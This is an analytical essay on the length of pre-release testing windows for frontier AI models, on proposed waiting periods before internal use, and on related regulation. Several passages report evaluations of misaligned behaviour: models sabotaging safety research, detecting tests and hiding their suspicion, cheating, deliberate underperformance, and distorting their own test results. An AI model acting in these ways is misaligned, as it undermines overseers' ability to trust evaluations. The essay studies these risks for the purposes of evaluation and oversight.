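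No dated window since September 2024 is longer than four weeks, and there is no clear trend in their length. METR's active work on OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight calendar days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. The eight days began on Thursday 13 November and included six working days, so AISI's working time halved. The seven days with Sonnet 4.5 ran from Monday to Monday and included five working days.

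### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved said the newer testing was less thorough and short of resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3.

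The newspaper's comparison of six months with "days" is rough. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release but never said how long any of them had the model, so six months may be the length of the whole programme, while "days" is what some individual testers got. METR worked on o3 and o4-mini for at least 15 days, so at least one tester had more than a few days. But METR had six days with o1-preview seven months earlier, which makes the newspaper's account believable and suggests that much of the reduction happened before o3.

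Goldbach (2025) reproduces OpenAI's reply from the article. The company said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and had thoroughly tested its models and mitigated their risks, especially catastrophic ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

That answer is reasonable for benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues cut their agent tests from weeks to hours by adding machines. It is weaker as a response to the *Financial Times*'s more specific complaint about fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models on dangerous subjects such as biology to see how much a determined misuser could get out of the models. This work requires custom datasets and outside experts, and the newspaper found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models.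 The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such work and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do.

A short window explains only part of that omission. Experts can assemble a dataset before a model exists and reuse it on the next one, so only the training run and the tests have to fit in the window.

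### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI had six days to react to them before releasing the model on 7 August. The four weeks before the release contained 20 weekdays, the number of business days that is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice. METR had all 20 only if its access lasted until the day before the release, which is unclear from public documents.

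METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. Extra time can explain only part of the improvement, since METR had spent between 15 days and three weeks on o3 a few months earlier. The report also describes two changes in method.

METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Software can process thousands of these records in parallel, so the method suits a short testing window, provided the developer shares the reasoning.

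The other change was an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, whose answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues mention one such assurance, in which OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The value of such answers depends on the developer's candour, as with METR's later questionnaire about Claude Mythos 5.2.

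Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation science had together allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

METR also used the three weeks to assess the risk from future models. It concluded that, unless progress broke sharply from its trend, incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or spread copies of itself outside human control. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that such risks can arise before a public release, so it tries to set an upper limit on what later development could produce.

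This approach makes the exact length of the window less important. A conclusion about the next few months of development is still useful a week after the release, whereas a verdict on whether to release a model must come before the release. But the conclusion is valid only while the trend holds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed just over three months later and needed another two weeks of work. METR expected extending the approach to rapidly improving models to take considerable effort.

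### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

AISI spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. It checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic's staff used it for that work, and found no sabotage. AISI also compared the model with two predecessors, and Anthropic published the figures in the system card.

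| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Three days were enough for this largely because AISI already had a set of tasks and results from earlier models for comparison. More machines or days could have added repetitions but would not have solved the problem visible in the table, which is that Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at telling tests from real use and the least likely to mention it. AISI warned that the model might behave differently outside a test, might sabotage research only extremely rarely, or might wait until it was confident it would not be caught. AISI also tried only a limited number of scenarios and did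 not look at any danger other than sabotaged research.

Apollo Research received a checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on the following Monday. In preliminary tests, it saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The card does not specify how long Apollo had access, but miclchen writes that, according to Apollo, it was less than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release.

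Apollo needed new experiments that depended on the results of its preliminary tests. Running the existing tests on a thousand machines would have produced more records of a model that suspected it was being tested. In the lower bound from parallel computing, the limiting term was the chain of dependent steps $S$, not the workload $W$.

Apollo saw high levels of voiced suspicion, while AISI saw it in only 2.3% of interactions. These results may not conflict, because the two evaluators used different scenarios and may have had different snapshots of the model. AISI's figure probably reflects its own tests as much as the model, and it gives little idea of how often the model would voice suspicion elsewhere.

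CAISI had one week to red-team Opus 4.6 with other US government partners. It assessed whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas in a national security context. The card describes the aim and length of this work but gives no result. Of the three outside tests of the model's dangers, one ended without an assessment and the card gives no finding from another, so counting outside evaluators would overstate how much the card shows about those dangers.

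Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to distort its test results. The company thought the risk was small in this case because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that staff under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Using an older, better-understood model for these jobs would avoid part of the problem, but the work would be slower.

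### What a window's length leaves out

A window shows how long evaluators spent testing, which may differ from how long they needed. AISI and Apollo tested the same model at about the same time, but only one thought it had enough to report. The table also doesn't show how many people worked on the tests, how much of the window they lost to technical faults, or whether they could see the model's reasoning. Miclchen also warns that evaluators who get access seven days before launch may not spend all seven days evaluating.

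Changing the length of a test can also change its result. In the trial where biologists wrote a protocol for making a virus, they had more time with some models than with others.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The longer the participants had, the fewer errors they made, even though Opus 4.6 is the newest of these models. Anthropic says the different conditions may explain some of the differences. These figures don't show whether Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 or its users were just more rushed. Shortening such a trial could unintentionally make a new model look safer.

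The disclosed windows are also an unrepresentative sample. Miclchen includes only evaluations with a published or roughly stated length, and notes that many models went through outside tests of unpublished length. It is hard to say which way this biases the table, because developers have a reason to mention long windows and evaluators have a reason to mention short ones as a caveat, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 took "only three weeks".

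The table has a clearer bias because it leaves out models that no outsider tested before release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models with the note "No company involvement". Anyone can download these models, so METR could test them without the companies' help, but only after release. Google has a single entry on miclchen's list, and Meta and xAI have none. An average of the table would therefore reflect how OpenAI and Anthropic treat a few favoured evaluators more than it would reflect practice across the industry.

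### Checkpoints and released models

Many of these evaluators tested an earlier version of the model than the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI tested early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. A former OpenAI technical employee told the *Financial Times* that it was bad practice to test checkpoints and then release an updated model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

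According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, some snapshots of the model did better on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore counted the highest score any snapshot reached in each area. This is a sensible precaution, but an external evaluator with only one snapshot can't take it, and might receive the one that is weakest in the area under test.

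A brief second test on the final model removes much of the doubt about whether earlier findings apply to it. AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the released version. Repeating automated tests can take only hours if the scripts already work, but work by human experts, such as Anthropic's biology trials for Mythos Preview, is much harder to repeat.

Another solution is to wait for the final model. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. The guide is useful in a short testing window because evaluators don't have to work out a good set-up themselves. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.

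Longer access can worsen the mismatch between the tested model and the released one. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so the version that evaluators receive at the start may differ too much from the released one. A developer that finishes training five days before release can offer five days with the final model or a month with a series of earlier ones. It would have to postpone the release to offer a month with the final model.

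### What short access rules out

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators can use public benchmarks, shared prompts and basic red teaming in that time, which give a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually can't build a scaffold suited to the new model, so they may underestimate how dangerous it is. They also don't have time to study much internal information, so receiving it helps them less.

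Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Even the lowest, meant for minor updates and models that pose little risk, includes at least 20 business days. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no company appeared to have given evaluators more than that. Most of the testing windows with a stated length in the table are much shorter.

Short windows fit release schedules, take less of the developer's staff time and still give customers and governments some assurance. If every minor update needed four weeks of outside testing, developers might release fewer updates or call on evaluators less often, and the few qualified evaluators would have less time for the models that matter most.

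Charnock and colleagues' argument for longer windows does not separate the benefit of calendar time from the benefit of extra labour. They assume that an evaluator has the same number of staff however long the window is, so in their analysis more days always mean more expert hours. Their paper reviews published evaluations and draws on discussions with experts, but it includes no experiment that gives one team a week with a model and a similar team a month.

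Apollo's experience is the best evidence in these disclosures that calendar time itself matters. But Anthropic has shown that software can do some of the adapting that people lack time for. In an automated investigation of Opus 4.6, it launched 20 auditing agents in parallel, collected their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated the cycle about 50 times.

That makes about 1,000 investigations in a chain of 50 steps. If each step took an hour, the chain would take about two days. A human team that met every morning to choose the day's tests would need ten working weeks. Among other things, the agents confirmed that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help making controlled drugs but sometimes agreed when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an exam question.

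Automation of this kind shortens the sequence of testing steps. It works best for narrow faults that a model can detect in a transcript. Apollo had to design experiments that even a model that can detect tests would treat as real use, and nothing in the system card suggests that the agents could have designed them.

### Evaluators who stay

Evaluators could also work inside the company continuously, with no fixed testing window. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that they have company equipment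 and workspace. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

Evaluators who stay on site should need less time before each release because they already have accounts, know the internal tools and remember what went wrong with the last model. An embedded team has to do most of the learning described in the red-teaming example only once. It can also follow a model through training and design tests for what it sees, instead of discovering an obstacle 12 days before launch, as Apollo did.

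Three METR publications from the autumn of 2026 give an early idea of what deeper access adds. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. The reviewers did not have the new level of access and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

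Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October and November reviews cover different dangers, so the sharper disagreement in November can't be attributed to better access alone. But judging whether AI is speeding up a company's research depends heavily on internal records, which time with the model alone would not supply.

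METR published its main findings the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR state its overall conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because rival developers might have used it to speed up their own work. METR was allowed to list what it had left out. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain how to combine the evidence. An evaluator with unlimited time on site would still face that uncertainty. Readers can also check less of the reasoning than they could with an ordinary benchmark.

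These reviews were not quick either. The November review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Part of that delay came before the embedded team started, and such a team might well give a quick opinion before a release. But the results published so far concern the company's general level of risk more than whether to release a particular model.

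SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement can't work as oversight. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

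The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. Companies give METR free access to their models, but it takes no payment for its evaluations. Since SE Gyges wrote, METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. An embedded team that finds something alarming two days before a launch can ask for more time, but the company decides whether to wait.

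## Fixed testing and waiting periods in rules and proposals

A rule can require a company to wait a set number of days before releasing or using a model, rather than leaving the decision to wait to the company. Some rules reserve those days for testing. Others only forbid a certain use of the model until the days have passed, whether or not anyone tests it.

### Twenty business days in Europe

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, such as help with a biological attack. Under the code, "at least 20 business days" (about four weeks) is an appropriate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

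Because the figure applies only to most cases, a developer can argue that a quick benchmark needs less time. It is also a minimum, so reaching day 20 doesn't make an evaluation adequate if its method takes eight weeks.

The code is voluntary. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't set a number of days for testing. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet these requirements, while others must show it another way. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Giving testers 15 business days would not in itself break the Act, though the developer might have to explain why that was enough.

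The code's requirement for external evaluators also has exceptions. A developer can do without them if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception saves time on minor updates. But someone has to judge whether the new model is as safe as the old one, and if they rely on fast tests, the exception has the same weakness as any proxy test.

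AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent testing organisations. It covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Evaluators can press developers to meet the standard by refusing work that falls short of it, but a developer can then use a less strict evaluator or release the model without an outside test.

### Up to 30 days for the US government

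In June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified set of benchmarks, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms that use it early.

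The American and European periods are almost equally long, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, but the European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum. A government team that finished in three days would comply with the order, but a team that needed 40 days would have to ask the developer to allow more time voluntarily. A maximum protects developers from an open-ended review but does not guarantee evaluators enough time.

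The 30 days are only part of the process, because somebody also has to run the classified benchmarks to determine whether the model is covered. The public does not know how long that takes. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only for its biological capabilities would presumably fall outside the scheme.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency can catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards. It concedes that an extra assessor would take time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Those would save set-up time, but a review between the developer and the deciding agency would still add time unless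 the centres did most of their work on the benchmarks before a model arrived.

The detailed framework is harder to assess because its text may not be public. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. To plan around the 30 days, a developer or outside evaluator needs to know when the period starts and whether it restarts if the developer changes the model, and neither is clear from the order's 30-day figure alone.

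### Two governments testing in turn

In September 2026, the United States asked to test new models before AISI does. If two institutes need $a$ and $b$ days, testing takes the larger of $a$ and $b$ days when they can work at the same time, and $a+b$ days when one has to finish before the other starts.

| US test | AISI test | Both at the same time | One after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 days | 8 days | 15 days |
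| 30 days | 8 days | 30 days | 38 days |
| 30 days | 28 days | 30 days | 58 days |

The first row uses the time the two institutes had with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released that model 11 days after AISI first got access, so 15 days of testing would not have fit before release. The last row combines the American maximum with 20 business days for AISI. Neither institute does more work in the last column than in the previous one, and more staff at AISI would not help while it had no model to test.

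If the developer keeps its release date, the days given to the United States come out of AISI's testing time. With 11 days in total and seven for the United States, AISI would have four, two of which could fall on a weekend. AISI tested Opus 4.6 in three working days, but only for one danger and with tasks it already had.

Testing one after the other has some advantages. AISI could concentrate on what the Americans had not covered, provided they shared their results, which may be difficult when the benchmarks are classified. The developer could also fix a weakness before AISI started, so AISI would test something closer to the released model. But the American results would then be for an older version, and someone would have to check whether they still applied.

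### Waits before a model improves its successors

Other proposals concern how developers use models internally. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on this process.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models.

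Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

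The exemption makes sense because a waiting period would lose much of its purpose if safety researchers had no access to the model. But it leaves two gaps. Work on training software or data can serve both safety and capability, so someone has to decide whether each job is exempt. The new model may also help write the software that tests it, which is the risk Anthropic described when its staff used Opus 4.6 that way under time pressure.

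The 14 days would also not replace the 24-hour test that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview. That test kept the model out of the company's agentic tools altogether. The new commitment only restricts using a model to work on its successor, and a model can delete other people's jobs or search for withheld passwords while doing other work.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the forum user annawang (2026), proposes a stricter and more detailed version. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of calendar days afterwards, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing and further training.

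The wait would apply to a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. An absolute minimum level of capability would keep harmless models out of the scheme, and a developer that wrongly said a model was not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and a patched one could counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke that decision.

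The hash ties the waiting period to one exact set of weights, so the rule doesn't depend on when training ended, which can be hard to date. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing its training. A waiting period that starts with the first usable version may end before the final version exists. Starting it with the final version avoids that problem, but staff could use earlier versions in the meantime unless the rule covers them too.

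The drawback is that repairing a model changes its weights, which restarts the waiting period. If testers find a fault on day nine of a ten-day wait and the developer fixes it the same day, the fixed version is not available until day 19. The faulty version would be available on day ten, so the developer has a reason to leave small faults unfixed. The emergency exemption would not cover such a case.

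Several checkpoints can be in the waiting period at once, and annawang expects developers to submit them throughout training. If a developer submitted one a week under a 90-day wait, about 13 would be waiting at any time. After the first 90 days, one would finish the wait each week, so the wait would delay each checkpoint without reducing how many become available per week. Submitting this many checkpoints would multiply the testing, unless evaluators concentrated on some of them.

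The post also rejects a rule that would block training of the next checkpoint, for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they would keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next training run might produce a larger jump.

### Ninety days in public

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes Amodei's waiting period but would start it only when the model is publicly released. Under his proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

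This would supply a large amount of varied work by people who are not trying to help the developer, which short internal tests lack. Patel also thinks that companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models. Each release takes work on safeguards, legal review and general-purpose skills, which slows research, and companies may come to see more profit in reaching superintelligence first.

Patel argues that a company that can't trust its monitoring to stop a user from making a bioweapon can't trust it to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model. This is his response to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release. He thinks the problems a developer must solve for public use are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

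That is partly right. Weak monitoring is a problem in both places, but public release also exposes the model to strangers who want to misuse it, a danger that hardly exists inside the company. A developer could have a model that behaves well and still be unable to stop determined outsiders from getting weapons advice out of it. Under his rule, the developer would have to solve that problem before using the model for research, and judging from red teaming, nobody can predict how many rounds of repair that takes. Someone who wants to slow the process down would see the extra delay as a benefit.

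| Proposal | Clock starts | What the developer may not do | What it may still do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | After training | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable | Other work | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's own wait | After training | The same | Safety and security work, among other uses | 14 days |
| annawang | When an auditor receives the hash | Use the checkpoint internally | Safety testing, further training, authorised emergency use | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
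| Patel | At public release | Use the model to build its successor | Serve the public | At least 90 days |

### How much delay a wait causes

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. It uses the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In the model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

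Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, published estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
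| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

According to Gould and Bostock, the delay is small because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A simplified calculation shows the effect. It is not the AI Futures model. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the ability of the model that researchers use, and that ability doubles every $T_0$ days when they can use each new model at once. With a wait of $w$ days, they use a model that is $w$ days old. If ability now doubles every $T$ days, that model is weaker than the newest by a factor of $2^{w/T}$, and research is slower by the same factor:

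$$T = T_0 \times 2^{w/T}.$$

| Wait | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 100 days | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 109 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 136 days | 34 days |
| 90 days | 151 days | 43 days |
| 270 days | 228 days | 87 days |

At the slower pace, a 60-day wait adds 36 days to each doubling. These delays accumulate, so a 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days in total. At the faster pace, the same wait makes each doubling take more than three times as long. Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and the last column supports the comparison, since a wait fixed in calendar days has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger effect once it is fast.

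Real research also depends on experiments, chips and people, which don't slow down when staff use an older model, so the true effect at a given pace is probably smaller than in the table. The 270-day row corresponds to an idea from the AI Futures Project, which annawang quotes, that only AIs trained at least nine months ago should do or assist with AI research.

Häggström more simply estimated that 14-day waits would add 84 days of delay if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return and nothing happens during each wait. He called these assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock found a delay of 37 days, less than half his figure. He considers the commitment wholly inadequate and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

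The modelled figures have several limitations. Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions, and that he generously assumed a 60-to-90-day rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The proposal, however, covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Both sets of estimates come from one group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The result also depends most on the period when AI does nearly all AI research, which nobody has observed.

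Still, the estimates are good enough to compare with Amodei's argument, in an earlier essay, that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay those capabilities that long. Their estimates would have to be off by a factor of about three for a 60-day wait to add even one year. Lifland is less critical, though his numbers are similar. He calls the waiting period promising, wants it to be longer, and thinks a 14-day wait is useful practice.

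The total delay matters less to evaluators than what they can do during each wait. A rule that postponed superintelligence by only four months would still give them 60 days with every significant new model before it began to contribute to the next one. That is far more time than they usually get, but it helps only if someone uses it for testing, which neither Anthropic's commitment nor the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days requires. Amodei treats mandatory testing as a separate principle.

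### Where the numbers come from

None of the proposals explains its number of days by adding up how long tests take. Amodei uses the 60 to 90 days to distinguish mundane uses of AI in research from models that build their successors without human involvement. That is a reason for a waiting period, but it would equally support 30 or 200 days. Anthropic describes its 14 days only as a short first step.

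annawang argues that the period should grow as models become more capable, because their problems become harder to bring out in a short test. Examples are problems that appear in large groups of agents, in long tasks or in a model's use of memory. This is the closest thing to a derivation of the period, but it doesn't establish how long the period should be. The European code's 20 business days at least refers to evaluation work, though the same figure can hardly suit both a benchmark and a study with human participants.

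These periods look rather arbitrary compared with how long actual tests take. Fourteen days include ten working days, which is enough for benchmarks, replaying old conversations and a first round of red teaming, but is half the length of the four-week trial of chatbot use. The laboratory sessions in the biology trial lasted 58 days, so a 60-day wait would leave two days for recruiting, training and analysis. A 90-day wait would leave 32 days, which might be enough if the team had prepared everything and needed only a preliminary result.

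A fixed period can be useful even if its exact length wasn't derived from anything. Speed limits are round figures too, and a rule must be definite to be enforceable. But a legislator who picks 60 days shouldn't assume that any particular test can be completed in that time.

### A date or a condition

The alternative to a fixed period is to let a developer release a model once specified tests are complete and the results are acceptable, however long that takes. The earlier red-teaming example, with three rounds of repair and a final clean test, takes 31 working days. A 20-day rule would allow release in the middle of the third search, two working days before the testers found the third weakness. If release depended on test results instead, the developer would have to wait until the final test was clean. A developer with a harmless model could also release it sooner than a fixed period would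 allow.

Besides waiting periods, Amodei wants the law to stop developers from training or deploying models that pass set levels of ability while their safety and security lag behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports government power to block or deter deployments that carry a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad powers.

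The bills before Congress also rely mainly on conditions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is unclear whether any of the proposals would set a minimum testing period.

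Conditions are difficult to apply because somebody has to decide whether a developer has met them. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls about blocking models are unavoidable, given the state of the science of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. However, he prefers to slow progress by capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows how hard these judgements are, even with extensive internal data.

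A fixed period needs much less judgement. An auditor can use a hash and a calendar to check whether 60 days have passed, and a company under commercial pressure can't shorten the period by declaring its tests complete. Evaluators can also plan around a period they know in advance, and follow up a strange result in week two without asking for a delay. Someone still has to judge which models are significantly more capable and which research counts as safety work.

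A rule could combine the two. If the fixed minimum is $F$ days and the required tests take $C$ days including repairs, the developer could go ahead after

$$\max(F,\ C)$$

days. The minimum would stop a company from rushing an easy verdict, and the condition would stop a release when the calendar ran out before the tests did. Harmless models would still wait $F$ days, so $F$ should be fairly short, perhaps closer to 20 business days than to 90. That leaves most of the work to the condition, with all the arguments over what counts as an acceptable result.

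Anthropic's other steps in November 2026 follow both patterns. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, according to Parekh. That pause has no end date, and Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough.

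## The cases compared in one minimum schedule

A developer with a finished model usually needs several of these evaluations, and some can overlap. How soon it can decide on a release therefore depends on how long each one takes and how much they overlap.

| Evaluation | Observed duration | What runs in parallel | What sets the minimum | What can be ready beforehand | Faster proxy, and what it misses |
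|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks (HAL) | Hours | Tasks | The slowest task, then people's checks | Tasks, software, several scaffolds | A few chosen items; may miss abilities that older models lacked |
| Audit before internal use (Claude Mythos Preview) | 24 hours | Scenarios and assessments | The longest session, then review | Scenarios, a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot | Is a proxy for weeks of staff use; misses rare behaviour in long sessions |
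| Replayed conversations (OpenAI) | Not published | Replies | The longest reply or agent task, then checks | Conversations, grading instructions | Is a proxy for real use; misses new uses and very rare failures |
| Red teaming of safeguards (Anthropic) | Seven days to two months | Attackers, automated attempts | One attacker's learning; repair before retest | Recruitment, practice on earlier versions | Automated attacks; miss methods that people invent |
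| Laboratory trial (Active Site) | 58 days, then 180 to publication | Participants, sites | Learning and cell growth | Design, approval, recruitment | Planning trials and question sets; miss the laboratory work |
| Chatbot trial (OpenAI and MIT) | 28 days | Participants | Participants' daily lives | Design, approval, recruitment | Simulated users; miss lasting effects on people |
| Long autonomous tasks (METR, Andon Labs) | 8 to 17 hours for a simulated year | Separate runs | The longest run | Tasks and human times | Simulated months; miss real customers |
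| External review (METR, AISI and others) | Three working days to about four weeks | Evaluators with separate subjects | Follow-up tests designed after the first results | Accounts, tasks, results for older models | Tests of an earlier checkpoint; miss later changes |

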